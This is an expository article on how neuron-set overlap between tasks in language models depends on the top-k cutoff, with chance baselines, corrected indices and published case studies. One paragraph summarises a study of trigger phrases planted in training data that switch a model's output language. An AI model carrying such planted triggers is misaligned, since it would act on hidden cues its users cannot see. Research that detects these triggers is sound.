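# How the overlap between two tasks' neuron sets depends on the top-k cutoff or threshold

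## How neuron sets are selected and compared

Neuron overlap measures how far a neural network relies on the same neurons for two different tasks. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, use it to test, for instance, whether arithmetic and grammar depend on the same parts of a large language model. They usually score every neuron for each task, keep the highest-scoring neurons as that task's set, and count the neurons that the two sets share. This requires a cutoff, and there is no theory for choosing it. Two tasks that seem to share no neurons at one cutoff can share most of them at another.

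### Neurons and tasks

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. The MLP expands the token's vector into a longer one, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back to the original size. A neuron is one entry of that longer vector, and its activation is its value at a given token. Mistral-Small-24B, a mid-sized open model, has 40 layers of 32,768 neurons each, or 1,310,720 in all.

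The neurons' position before the projection back down matters. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, meaning small subsets of units that reproduce a behaviour by themselves. Circuits built from the MLP's middle entries were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the entries of its output. The paper's hypothesis is that the nonlinear function encourages single middle entries to carry a meaning of their own because it acts on each one separately, which it does not do to the output entries.

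In this literature, a task is a set of prompts with known right answers, and the prompts normally come in pairs. For example, "The keys on the table" should be followed by "are", and the altered version, "The key on the table", by "is". Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, built 46 tasks this way, with between 204 and 2,664 pairs in each, and kept only the pairs on which a model got both versions right. Each pair also needs an answer metric, a number that measures how strongly the model favours the right answer. A common choice is the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right next token minus its raw score for the wrong one.

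### Scoring a neuron

Activation patching directly tests whether a neuron affects the model's answer. The researcher runs the model on the altered prompt, replaces one neuron's activation with its value from the original prompt, and records how much the answer metric changes. Each neuron needs a separate run, so a single prompt pair in Mistral-Small-24B would need 1.3 million runs.

Attribution patching estimates all of those effects at once. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed it as a linear approximation to activation patching, and the version that Han and colleagues use gives neuron i the score

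score(i) = (activation on original − activation on altered) × gradient

where the gradient is the rate at which the answer metric changes as neuron i's activation changes, with everything else fixed. Suppose a neuron has activation 2.0 on "keys" and 0.5 on "key", and the gradient is 0.1. Its score is 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, an estimate that the neuron contributes 0.15 to the logit difference. A second neuron with the same jump in activation but a gradient of zero scores zero: it registers the difference between singular and plural, but nothing downstream of it affects the verb. Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every neuron. That economy is why Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, could apply the approximation to whole networks of connections.

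The score covers only what differs between the two prompts in a pair. Nanda's example is a pair of sentences about John and Mary that differ in who hands over a bag. Patching between them doesn't show how the model determines that the next word should be a name, because that is true of both prompts. Two tasks could therefore share many neurons that appear in neither set.

The scores are also estimates, and Nanda recommended using them to generate hypotheses that stricter methods would then check. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two classes of failure in the approximation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to nonlinear steps downstream of the patched unit. In their example, one GPT-2 attention head ranks 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, so selecting the top 20 heads by attribution patching,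 to match the circuit's known size, leaves it out. Attribution patching may be more reliable for MLP neurons. A second-order correction cut the error by 72–90% for attention heads but by only 2–7% for neurons measured after the nonlinear function, which Zhang and Wang take as a sign that those neurons' effects are already close to linear.

Other scoring methods keep the same product but compute the gradient differently. Integrated gradients averages it over several points between the two prompts, and relevance patching (RelP) computes it through a version of the model with linear stand-ins for the nonlinear steps. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, scored the neurons of five models with both methods. The two sets for the same task had an average Jaccard index (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set) of only 0.16, so any claim about overlap between tasks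 applies only to the scoring method used.

### From scores to a set

The simplest selection rule keeps a fixed number k of neurons for each task. A top-percentile rule instead keeps a fixed fraction q = k/N of the N neurons in the pool, which makes models of different sizes easier to compare. Han and colleagues sum each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task and keep the top 0.1%.

A score threshold keeps every neuron whose score exceeds a chosen value. Arora and colleagues vary the size of their circuits this way. For a single task, using a threshold is equivalent to using a fixed k, since raising the threshold has the same effect as lowering k. When two tasks are compared, however, the same threshold can keep 200 neurons for one and 2,000 for the other, whereas a fixed k keeps the same number for both.

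Li and Subramani use a consensus rule. They take the top K% of neurons separately for each prompt and include a neuron in the task's set only if it appears in at least a share P of those single-prompt sets. A neuron therefore can't enter the set just because it scores very high on a few prompts. Under this rule, K alone also doesn't determine the size of the final set. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 239,616 MLP neurons, K = 10% keeps about 24,000 neurons per prompt, but with P = 50% and integrated gradients the task sets average 2,242 neurons, just under 1% of the total.

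Each of these rules leaves further choices open, and papers often settle them in half a sentence.

Neurons can be ranked by signed or absolute score. A negative score marks a neuron whose activation on the original prompt pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Han and colleagues drop these neurons, so two tasks could share many of them without any effect on their measured overlap. Ranking by absolute score would count them, but it is also more sensitive to one kind of error. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt the errors of many MLP neurons share one sign. If every score were too low by the same amount, the signed order would stay the same, but the absolute order would change because small positive scores would shrink towards zero and negative scores would grow in magnitude.

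Neurons can also be ranked all together or layer by layer. A global ranking lets a task's neurons concentrate in the layers with high scores. Han and colleagues' sets seem to come from a global ranking. They sit mostly in the middle and late layers, and only the language tasks have many neurons in the early ones. A quota per layer would have made this distribution more even by forcing early-layer neurons into the arithmetic sets too, which would have changed the overlap.

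The size of a set chosen by a percentage cutoff also depends on the pool of neurons it is drawn from. Han and colleagues describe their sets as the top 0.1% of neurons with positive scores, but the sizes they report, from 1,311 to 2,523, match 0.1% of all the MLP neurons in their smallest and largest models. If about half the scores were positive, taking 0.1% of only the positive-scoring neurons would give sets about half as large. Papers also handle token positions differently. Han and colleagues score neurons only at the last token of the prompt, Li and Subramani add up the scores over all positions, and Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at two positions as two separate units. Under that last convention, the pool grows with the length of the prompt, and the top 100 units can include fewer than 100 distinct neurons.

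### Measures of overlap

Let A and B be the neuron sets for two tasks, and let m be the number of neurons in their intersection. This count means little without the sizes of the sets, so researchers normalize it, and the common measures differ only in the denominator.

When both sets have k members, the overlap fraction is f = m/k, the share of each task's neurons that the other task also uses. The Jaccard index J divides m by the number of neurons in either set. With equal sets that number is 2k − m, since adding k and k counts the shared neurons twice. So

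J = m/(2k − m)

and dividing top and bottom by k gives

J = f/(2 − f), or the other way round, f = 2J/(1 + J).

Both measures run from 0 for disjoint sets to 1 for identical ones, but J is lower than f for any partial overlap. Two tasks that share half their neurons have f = 0.5 and J = 0.33. The relative gap is largest when the overlap is small, where J is about half of f. Most published neuron overlaps are low, so a reader who mistakes J for the share of common neurons will underestimate that share by nearly a factor of two.

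The overlap coefficient divides m by the size of the smaller set. It equals f when the sets are the same size, but otherwise it can differ greatly from J. For example, if all 100 neurons in A are also among the 1,000 in B, the coefficient is 1 and J is 0.1.

### Ten neurons, two tasks

This example uses a hypothetical model with ten neurons, numbered 1 to 10, and two tasks, subject-verb agreement and addition. For each task, the neurons rank as follows, from highest score to lowest.

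Agreement: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10

Addition: 3, 4, 1, 7, 2, 8, 9, 5, 10, 6

| k | Agreement set | Addition set | Shared neurons | f | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 1, 7 | 1, 3, 4 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3, 4, 1, 7, 2, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 10 | all ten | all ten | all ten | 1 | 1 |

A researcher who stopped at k = 2 would conclude that the two tasks use entirely separate neurons. At k = 4, the same scores support the opposite conclusion, because the sets share three of their four neurons. At k = 6, the sets share two-thirds of their neurons, only slightly more than the 60% that two random sets of six out of ten would share on average. At k = 10, the overlap is complete but uninformative, because each set contains every neuron in the model.

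### What researchers infer from the number

Low overlap at one cutoff is weak evidence that the model has separate circuits for the two tasks, since the overlap may be low only because the cutoff is strict and the tasks rank the same neurons in a slightly different order, as at k = 2 above. Han and colleagues report a mean Jaccard index of 12.9% for tasks in the same cognitive domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains, and they conclude that the domains rely on "largely distinct sets of neurons". To support this conclusion, they repeated the comparison at other cutoffs and also overwrote the top neurons of one task while the model performed another. Overwriting lowered accuracy by 25.9% on average within a domain and by 2.5% across domains.

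High overlap between two tasks' sets does not by itself show that the tasks share a mechanism. The cutoff may be so loose that any two sets would overlap, or the sets may share units that the model needs for every task. Li and Subramani cite an earlier study of GPT-2 Medium that treated a 78% overlap in attention heads between two tasks as evidence of a shared algorithm. They found the second problem in their own work when they selected attention heads and whole MLP blocks instead of neurons. Under integrated gradients, the sets for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, though the tasks were as different as two-digit addition and school science questions, and disabling another task's set hurt a task about as much as disabling its own.

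## The overlap that chance alone gives at each cutoff

Two sets of neurons usually share some members even when both are random, and the amount depends on the cutoff. To find the average, take one task's set of k neurons from a pool of N, and draw a second set of k at random from the same pool. Each neuron in the task's set has a k/N chance of being in the random one. There are k such neurons, so on average the two sets share

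k × k/N = k²/N neurons.

Dividing the expected overlap by k gives the chance overlap as a fraction, f = k/N = q, which equals the cutoff fraction. A researcher who keeps the top 5% of neurons for each of two unrelated tasks should expect the two sets to share 5% of their neurons. The conversion J = f/(2 − f) then gives a chance Jaccard index of about q/(2 − q).

Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, proved that this last formula is exact when each item enters each set independently with probability q. They studied the sets of habitats that two species occupy, but the same mathematics applies to sets of neurons. If both sets must have exactly k members, the average J is slightly higher, by about one part in 2k at small q, which is 5% for sets of ten and negligible for sets of a thousand.

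For a pool of 100,000 neurons, the baseline is as follows.

| Cutoff q | Neurons kept per task (k) | Neurons shared by chance | Chance f | Chance J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.053 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 25,000 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 1 |

The last row holds for any two tasks, so every overlap curve ends at 1. Some overlap is unavoidable once each set holds more than half the pool. At q = 75%, two tasks share at least two-thirds of their selected neurons, even if their neuron rankings are exactly reversed.

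No single value of J can therefore serve as the benchmark for "unrelated". The same problem arises in ecology. *Statistical analysis of co-occurrence patterns in microbial presence-absence datasets* criticizes a standard null model that sets the chance value of J at 0.33, which is right only if each species occupies half of all sites. For two species that each occupy 1% of sites, J = 0.1 is 20 times chance, but against a benchmark of 0.33 the species would seem to avoid each other.

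### Small sets and the role of luck

When k is small, the average overlap is a poor guide to any single comparison. With N = 100,000 and k = 100, random sets share 0.1 neurons on average, but about 90% of pairs share none and nearly all the rest share exactly one, which is ten times the chance average. A study of 46 tasks has 1,035 pairs, so if the sets were random and this small, about 100 pairs would show an overlap at least ten times the chance average.

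The hypergeometric distribution gives the exact probability that two random sets share m neurons:

P(m) = C(k, m) × C(N − k, k − m) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The numerator counts the ways to take m neurons from the first set and the other k − m from outside it, and the denominator counts all possible second sets. The standard deviation of m is about √(kq) × (1 − q). In the pool of 100,000, that is three times the mean at k = 100, a third of the mean at k = 1,000, and only 3% of it at k = 10,000.

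Adding up P(m) from the observed overlap to k gives a p-value, the probability that random sets would overlap at least as much. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used this test on attention heads. The developers of their models had planted short Latin phrases in the training data that make the models switch from English to French or German. Lasnier and colleagues compared the ten heads that matter most for such a trigger with the ten that matter most for the output language in ordinary text. The two sets shared three to six heads (Jaccard indices of 0.18 to 0.43). The index expected by chance was below 0.01, which corresponds to less than 0.2 of a shared head. They put the probability of five or more shared heads at under one in a million, and even three would occur in fewer than one random pair in a thousand. Small sets can therefore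 support a firm conclusion if they share several units rather than just one.

An overlap can be statistically significant but still small. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared the circuits for ten tasks, each circuit being a set of connections between model components. The median Jaccard index was 0.11, which they call low, yet nearly all the overlaps were significantly above chance. Average circuit sizes ranged from 0.71% of a model's connections for subject-verb agreement to 3.00% for a task about coloured objects, so even two circuits of the larger size would have a Jaccard index of only 0.015 by chance.

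Hanna and colleagues also point out that the significance of an overlap depends on how one models a random circuit. The hypergeometric baseline treats every unit as equally likely to enter a set, so it underestimates chance overlap when one type of component dominates every task's set, or when measurement noise favours the same neurons in both tasks.

### Three corrections for chance

A researcher can compare an observed overlap fraction with its chance value by dividing, by subtracting, or by subtracting and rescaling:

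- ratio to chance: f/q
- difference from chance: f − q
- chance-corrected index: (f − q)/(1 − q)

The difference is the simplest of these, and Chung and colleagues use the same correction for J under the name "centered" coefficient. The rescaled version dates from 2007, when Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed it for a problem in machine learning. Algorithms that choose input variables for a classifier often return different subsets when they run on different samples of the data, and Kuncheva wanted to measure how well those subsets agree. The measure had to increase with the number of shared items, have fixed bounds, and stay constant for random subsets of any size. Her solution was

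(observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

For two sets of k neurons that share m, this is (m − k²/N)/(k − k²/N), and dividing top and bottom by k gives (f − q)/(1 − q). The index is 0 on average for random sets and 1 for identical ones, so a value of 0.3 means the overlap is 30% of the way from chance to complete. It also equals the ordinary correlation between two lists of zeros and ones that mark which neurons belong to each set.

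Kuncheva tested the corrected index on ten random rankings. As k grew, the average Jaccard index rose steadily by chance alone, while the corrected index stayed near zero. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, repeated the experiment with 100 random subsets at each size and got the same result. They also extended the index to sets of unequal size and proved that their version is identical to Fleiss' kappa, a long-established measure of agreement between raters, when there are only two categories.

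The ratio behaves very differently across cutoffs. Since f can't exceed 1, the ratio can't exceed 1/q, and this ceiling drops tenfold whenever the cutoff becomes ten times looser. Two tasks with identical rankings, which share every neuron at every cutoff, would give these values:

| Cutoff q | Ratio f/q | Difference f − q | Corrected index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.99 | 1 |
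| 10% | 10 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.50 | 1 |

A falling ratio of observed to chance overlap is therefore not evidence that two tasks share mainly their top neurons. For example, if two tasks share 6% of their neurons at the top 0.1% and 50% at the top 10%, the ratio falls from 60 to 5, even though the shared fraction grows and the corrected index rises from 0.06 to 0.44.

The ratio to chance and the corrected index can also give opposite impressions at a single cutoff. Han and colleagues measured a mean Jaccard index of 3.0% for tasks in different domains at the top 0.1%. That is 60 times chance, but the corrected index for the same overlap is only about 0.06. The sets are largely distinct, as Han and colleagues concluded, but they overlap far more than independent sets would.

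In the ten-neuron example, the corrected index drops from 0.58 at k = 4 to 0.17 at k = 6, much more steeply than the raw overlap fraction. At k = 10 the index is zero divided by zero, which Kuncheva suggests treating as zero.

The ratio of observed overlap to chance overlap also depends on the measure. At high overlap, the ratio for J can be almost twice the ratio for f, because J rises more steeply as f approaches 1. A claim such as "80 times chance" is therefore ambiguous unless the measure is named.

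### Text-detection neurons in BERT

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (Blicharz and Grunwald, 2026) used the ratio to compare neuron sets for six related tasks. Each task was to distinguish human writing from the output of one text generator, such as GPT-4 or Cohere's Command model. BERT is an older, small language model, and "neurons" here means entries of the vector passed between layers, not entries of the longer vector inside the MLP. Taking the 768 entries at one token position after each of 12 layers gives a pool of 9,216 neurons.

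For each generator, a linear classifier was trained on each of 15 splits of the data, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The generator's set contained the neurons that received a non-zero weight in at least 12 of the splits, which gave sets of 45 to 62 neurons. Across the 15 pairs of generators, the mean Jaccard index was 0.073, about 24 times the chance value of about 0.003.

That average is well above chance but modest in absolute terms. Two sets share roughly 13% of their neurons, and the corrected index is about 0.12. Identical sets of this size would score about 340 times chance. When Blicharz and Grunwald compared selections from different splits of a single generator's data, the Jaccard index averaged between 0.67 and 0.76, or 150 to 230 times chance.

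The ratios for individual pairs are much less reliable, as the neuron counts behind them show. These counts can be calculated from the published Jaccard indices and set sizes.

| Pair | Shared neurons | Expected by chance | Published J ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere and Mistral | 21 | 0.30 | 86 |
| MPT and GPT-2 | 12 | 0.34 | 40 |
| MPT and Mistral | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |
| MPT and LLaMA | 1 | 0.27 | 4 |
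| MPT and GPT-4 | 0 | 0.34 | 0 |

The overlaps of 21 and 12 neurons are clearly not due to chance. However, the "4 times chance" ratio comes from one shared neuron, which more than a fifth of random pairs would have. A ratio of zero is no more informative, because about 70% of random pairs of that size share no neurons.

This matters for one of the paper's main conclusions. Blicharz and Grunwald divide the generators into base models (MPT and GPT-2) and instruction-tuned models (the other four), and they describe the overlap between the groups as near zero. When the pairs are pooled, MPT shares two neurons with the four instruction-tuned generators, compared with 1.2 expected by chance, so there is no sign that it shares more or fewer than chance would give. The overlap between the groups is low, but GPT-2 shares 11 neurons with the same four generators, about eight times the 1.4 expected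 by chance.

### Overlap below chance

Chance overlap is also a useful reference point when a measured overlap looks too low. In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) searched three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters for MLP neurons specific to English, code, Spanish or Chinese, and kept the top 2% for each. Most pairs of sets had a Jaccard index below 0.001 and the highest was 0.0029, which they interpret as near-complete disjointness.

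Two random sets that each contain 2% of the neurons would have J = 0.010. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, each set contains 5,017 of the 250,880 neurons, so two random sets would share about 100, with a standard deviation of 10. The English and code sets share only one neuron. If the English and code scores were unrelated, the overlap would be near 100, so something must be keeping neurons from appearing in both sets.

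The scoring rule explains much of this. Armstrong and colleagues rank neurons for Chinese by the share of their total activity across the four domains that falls on Chinese, not by how active they are on Chinese text. If one neuron has a mean activation of 3 in every domain and another has 0.7 on Chinese and 0.1 on each of the others, the first is more than four times as active on Chinese. But its Chinese share is only 25%, while the second neuron's is 70%, so the second ranks far higher. A neuron that is equally active in all four domains can hardly enter any set, however active it is. Armstrong and colleagues also remove the 0.1% of neurons with the highest average activity before ranking.

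Since a neuron's four shares add up to 1, a higher share for one domain leaves less for the others. If the four domains were statistically interchangeable, the correlation between any two domains' shares would be exactly −1/3, even if the activations were independent. The rule is reasonable for finding language-specific neurons, but it can't be used to test whether languages share neurons, because it selects against shared ones.

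The paper's control supports this reading. Armstrong and colleagues applied the same rule to four groups of academic subjects, for which they found no specialized neurons (neurons with more than 60% of their activity in one group). Five of the six pairs of sets still had Jaccard indices of 0.0015 or less, about as low as for the languages. Only the pair of biomedicine and elementary science reached the chance level, with an index of 0.012 to 0.016 depending on the model.

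The chance-corrected index would have made this problem hard to see, because its lowest possible value at small cutoffs is −q/(1 − q). At q = 2%, two sets with no neuron in common score −0.02, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary chance result. The ratio shows the problem more clearly, since the English and code sets in Qwen2.5-1.5B have about a hundredth of the overlap expected by chance. *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity* recommends another measure, alpha, whose estimates centre near zero for random sets of any size.

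Armstrong and colleagues have better evidence for language-specific neurons from an experiment that doesn't depend on overlap. They set each language's top 2% of neurons to zero and compared the model's prediction loss with its loss after zeroing the same number of random neurons. The loss on the matching domain was higher by an average of 1.8 to 3.4 nats per token, depending on the model, while the average change on the other domains was at most 0.06.

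## How the relation between two score lists shapes the overlap curve

Chance overlap, f = q, applies to tasks whose neuron scores are unrelated. If the scores are related, the shape of the overlap curve depends on where in the rankings the tasks agree. A correlation coefficient doesn't show where they agree, because it averages over every neuron in the pool, while the overlap at a strict cutoff depends only on the highest-ranked neurons.

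### Overlap as a probability

The overlap fraction at cutoff q is also a probability, namely that a neuron picked at random from task A's top q is in task B's top q too:

f(q) = P(both)/q

where P(both) is the share of the whole pool that belongs to both sets. If two sets of 1,000 from a pool of 100,000 share 130 neurons, P(both) is 0.13%, q is 1%, and f is 13%.

On a scatter plot with each neuron's score for A on the horizontal axis and its score for B on the vertical axis, a 1% cutoff selects a strip of neurons along the right edge and another along the top. The overlap fraction f is the share of neurons in the right-hand strip that are also in the top strip. Shuffling the B scores among the neurons outside both strips can change the correlation a great deal, but it doesn't change f at that cutoff.

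The overlap also depends only on the order of each task's scores. Taking the logarithm of one task's scores, if they are all positive, changes the ordinary correlation between the two lists but leaves every top-k set the same. Malevergne and Sornette (2002), in *Tail Dependence of Factor Models*, list this sensitivity among the defects of the correlation coefficient as a measure of dependence. Rank correlations don't have this defect, but they also cover the whole distribution, which makes them a poor guide to the extremes.

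### Normally distributed scores

In a bivariate normal distribution, each task's scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation ρ fully determines how the two sets of scores are related. Top-k overlap depends only on how each list ranks the neurons, so the results below also hold for any two score lists that become bivariate normal after an increasing transformation of each.

Let z be the normal score that a fraction q of neurons exceeds, which is 1.28 for q = 10%, 2.33 for 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%. Then

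P(both) = q² + (1/2π) ∫ exp(−z²/(1 + sin θ)) dθ, with θ running from 0 to arcsin ρ.

The first term is the chance overlap, and the integral is the overlap added by the correlation. The formula follows from one for the joint distribution in *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (Meyer, 2009). It starts from independence and adds up the growth in P(both) as the correlation rises from 0 to ρ. Substituting sin θ for each intermediate correlation removes a square root and gives the integral above.

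For ρ = 0.5 and q = 1%, chance contributes 0.010% and the integral 0.119%, so P(both) is 0.129% and f is 12.9%. Other cutoffs give these overlap fractions:

| Cutoff q | ρ = 0 (chance) | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 86% |
| 10% | 10% | 32% | 69% |
| 1% | 1% | 13% | 54% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5.4% | 44% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 2.3% | 36% |

Even when two score lists have a correlation of 0.9, their top 0.1% sets share fewer than half their neurons.

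To see why the overlap shrinks, take a neuron exactly at the cutoff z for task A. Its expected score for task B is only ρz, and its actual score scatters around that value with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). To reach B's cutoff as well, it must beat its expected score by

z × √((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)) standard deviations.

With ρ = 0.5, a neuron exactly at A's cutoff must score 0.74 standard deviations above its expected B score to reach B's top 10%, which happens 23% of the time. To reach the top 0.1%, it must score 1.78 standard deviations above, which happens 3.7% of the time. The values in the table are higher because neurons above A's cutoff have a better chance than neurons exactly at it. Meyer proves that, for positive correlations and cutoffs up to 50%, they are between 1 + (2/π) arcsin ρ and 1 + ρ times as high, or 1.33 to 1.5 times in this case. That puts f at the top 0.1% between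 5.0% and 5.6%, a range that can be used to check the integral.

The gap a neuron must make up grows in proportion to z, so for any ρ below 1 the overlap approaches zero as q shrinks, though very slowly when the correlation is high. At a cutoff of one in a million, which would keep about one neuron in Mistral-Small-24B, the expected overlap for ρ = 0.9 would still be 26%.

By the same reasoning, the gap narrows and f rises as the cutoff loosens. Under a bivariate normal relation, the overlap curve therefore never falls as k grows, whatever the correlation. If a measured curve clearly falls over some range of k, the relation between the two score lists cannot be bivariate normal.

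### When the overlap levels off

As q shrinks to zero, f approaches the coefficient of upper tail dependence. This coefficient comes from the statistics of extremes, where it measures, for instance, how often a stock has one of its worst days when the market does. *Dependence Measures for Extreme Value Analyses* (Coles, Heffernan and Tawn, 1999) is a standard reference.

The coefficient is zero for every bivariate normal distribution with ρ below 1, but the extremes can still be dependent. At ρ = 0.5 and q = 0.1%, two sets share 54 times as many neurons as expected by chance. For pairs whose coefficient is zero, Coles and his co-authors' second measure, chi-bar, describes how quickly the overlap shrinks. For the bivariate normal, chi-bar equals ρ. As q approaches zero, each tenfold reduction in q divides f by about 2.2 when ρ = 0.5, but by only 1.13 when ρ = 0.9. Gilleland's *taildep* documents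 an R function that estimates both measures from data.

For some score lists, the overlap levels off well above zero. Suppose a neuron's score for each task is the sum of a part shared by both tasks and a task-specific part. If all the parts are independent draws from one distribution with finite variance, the correlation between the two tasks' scores is 0.5. If that distribution is normal, the overlap follows the ρ = 0.5 column above and drops towards zero.

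If the parts instead have a power-law tail, doubling a high threshold cuts the number of neurons above it by a fixed factor rather than removing nearly all of them. The correlation is still 0.5, but f now levels off at 50%. This is because a very high total almost always comes from one enormous part rather than two fairly large ones. Half the time that part is shared, so the neuron ranks at the top for both tasks, and otherwise it is task-specific, so the neuron ranks at the top for only one.

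This model can be solved exactly if the score is the larger of the two parts instead of their sum. In that case, f is 54% at the top 10%, 50.4% at the top 1% and 50.0% at the top 0.1%. The normal scores with the same correlation as the power-law sums give 32%, 13% and 5.4% at the same cutoffs.

Oh and Patton (2015), in *Modelling Dependence in High Dimensions with Factor Copulas*, derive the tail dependence of a broad family of such shared-factor models. It depends on whether the shared factor or the individual fluctuations have the heavier tail. Malevergne and Sornette found that the tail dependence coefficient between a stock's return and the market return that drives it is zero when the market factor is normal. With a power-law factor, the coefficient can be positive, provided the stock's own fluctuations don't have a heavier tail than the factor. If the factor has the heavier tail, the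 coefficient is 1, as *Investigating Extreme Dependences* shows for one common family of power-law distributions.

A histogram of each task's scores can't show whether the overlap will level off, because the neurons with extreme scores on one task may not be the ones with extreme scores on the other. *On heavy-tailed risks under Gaussian copula* (2023) examines heavy-tailed variables whose ranks are related as in a bivariate normal distribution, and these have no tail dependence either.

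In practice, the limit cannot be measured, because a pool of N neurons has no cutoff stricter than 1/N and the smallest sets contain too few neurons to give a stable fraction. A researcher can see only whether the curve is flat or falling over the strictest cutoffs that still keep a reasonable number of neurons. With a correlation as high as 0.9, the slow decline in the normal case could easily be mistaken for a plateau.

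### Two pairs that change places

Since overlap curves can have different shapes, they can also cross. Take a pool of 100,000 neurons and two pairs of tasks:

- The tasks in pair 1 share 50 of their top 100 neurons, and their rankings are otherwise independent.
- The tasks in pair 2 have bivariate normal scores with ρ = 0.5.

| k | Pair 1: shared neurons | Pair 1: f | Pair 2: shared neurons | Pair 2: f |
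|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 5 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 59 | 6% | 129 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 1,040 | 10% | 3,240 | 32% |

Pair 1 has about ten times the overlap of pair 2 at k = 100, but pair 2 has three times the overlap of pair 1 at k = 10,000. The curves cross just above k = 500, so two research groups using the same scores would rank the pairs in opposite orders if one chose k = 300 and the other chose k = 1,000.

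Dividing by the chance overlap or subtracting it doesn't change which pair overlaps more at a given k, because both pairs have the same chance overlap. Switching to the Jaccard index doesn't change the order either, because J always rises with f.

Rank correlation is higher for pair 2 (about 0.48) than for pair 1 (about 0.0015), but it barely reflects pair 1's 50 shared top neurons because they are a tiny fraction of the pool. Those 50 may still be the most interesting finding in either pair, since they are among the most important neurons for both tasks. Pair 1 has only this small core in common, while pair 2 has broadly similar rankings and no distinct core, so neither pair simply overlaps more than the other.

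Pair 1's overlap falls from 50% at k = 100 to a minimum of about 4.4% near k = 2,200, because the fixed core becomes a smaller part of each set as k grows. Beyond that point, chance overlap grows faster than the core's share shrinks, so the overlap rises, eventually reaching 100%.

### A sweep over weights for German articles

A similar fall and rise appears in *Understanding or Memorizing?* (Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold, 2026), a study of whether language models choose the German word for "the" by an abstract rule or partly by memorized associations between words and contexts. The correct word depends on the noun's gender and grammatical case, but only six singular forms cover the twelve combinations. *Der*, for example, goes with masculine nouns in the nominative and with feminine nouns in the dative and genitive.

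Drechsel and colleagues used GRADIEND, which *The GRADIEND Python Package* (2026) describes as learning a reusable direction of change from a model's gradients. For a sentence with the article hidden, the gradient shows how each of the model's weights would have to change to make a different article more likely. GRADIEND compresses this gradient into a single number, then expands that number into a change for every weight. They trained it separately for 19 swaps, such as between *der* and *die* in the nominative. They then ranked the weights by the absolute size of the learned change and compared the top 1,000 for different swaps.

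The abstract of the paper refers to "neurons", but the ranked items are individual weights, the numbers by which a model multiplies its activations. In a model the size of GermanBERT, the smallest in the study, each MLP neuron has about 1,500 of them. Two swaps could thus affect the same neurons through different weights, and the measured overlap would miss it. The pool is also far larger than in a neuron study. The six models have from 109 million to 3.2 billion weights:

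- GermanBERT, GBERT, ModernGBERT and GermanGPT-2, which are German models
- EuroBERT and Llama 3.2 3B, which are multilingual

If the pool includes all of a model's weights, the top 1,000 make up less than 0.001% of it even in GermanBERT, where two random sets of that size would share about 0.01 weights on average.

The measured overlaps are far larger. Drechsel and colleagues grouped swaps that exchange the same two articles in different grammatical settings and reported the largest overlap between any two swaps in each group. Averaged over the six models, this maximum ranges from 75% to 90%, depending on the articles. For a control group of four swaps, built from four settings that all take different articles, the average maximum is 39%.

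Using the maximum favours groups with more swaps. The *der*–*die* group has five swaps and therefore ten pairs, while four of the groups have only one pair. This may explain some of the differences between article groups, but not the gap to the control group, which has six pairs and still scores far lower. The control overlap is tens of thousands of times the chance level, so even swaps of different articles rely heavily on the same weights. Some control swaps share one article, which probably contributes to this.

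To justify k = 1,000, Drechsel and colleagues plotted the overlap of every pair within a group against k. The curves vary, but many have the same three ranges.

When the overlap is high and fairly stable at small to intermediate k, the sets consist mainly of weights that rank near the top for every swap in the group. As k grows within this range, the newly added weights are shared about as often as those already in the sets, so the shared fraction barely changes. A heavy-tailed shared factor would produce this plateau. Drechsel and colleagues warn against making k very small, because the overlap then depends on ranking noise and a few extreme weights.

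**At intermediate to large k, the shared fraction f falls** because the sets now take in weights whose ranks differ more from swap to swap. The number of shared weights still grows, but more slowly than the sets. For example, if two swaps share 800 of their top 1,000 weights and 4,400 of their top 10,000, f drops from 80% to 44%.

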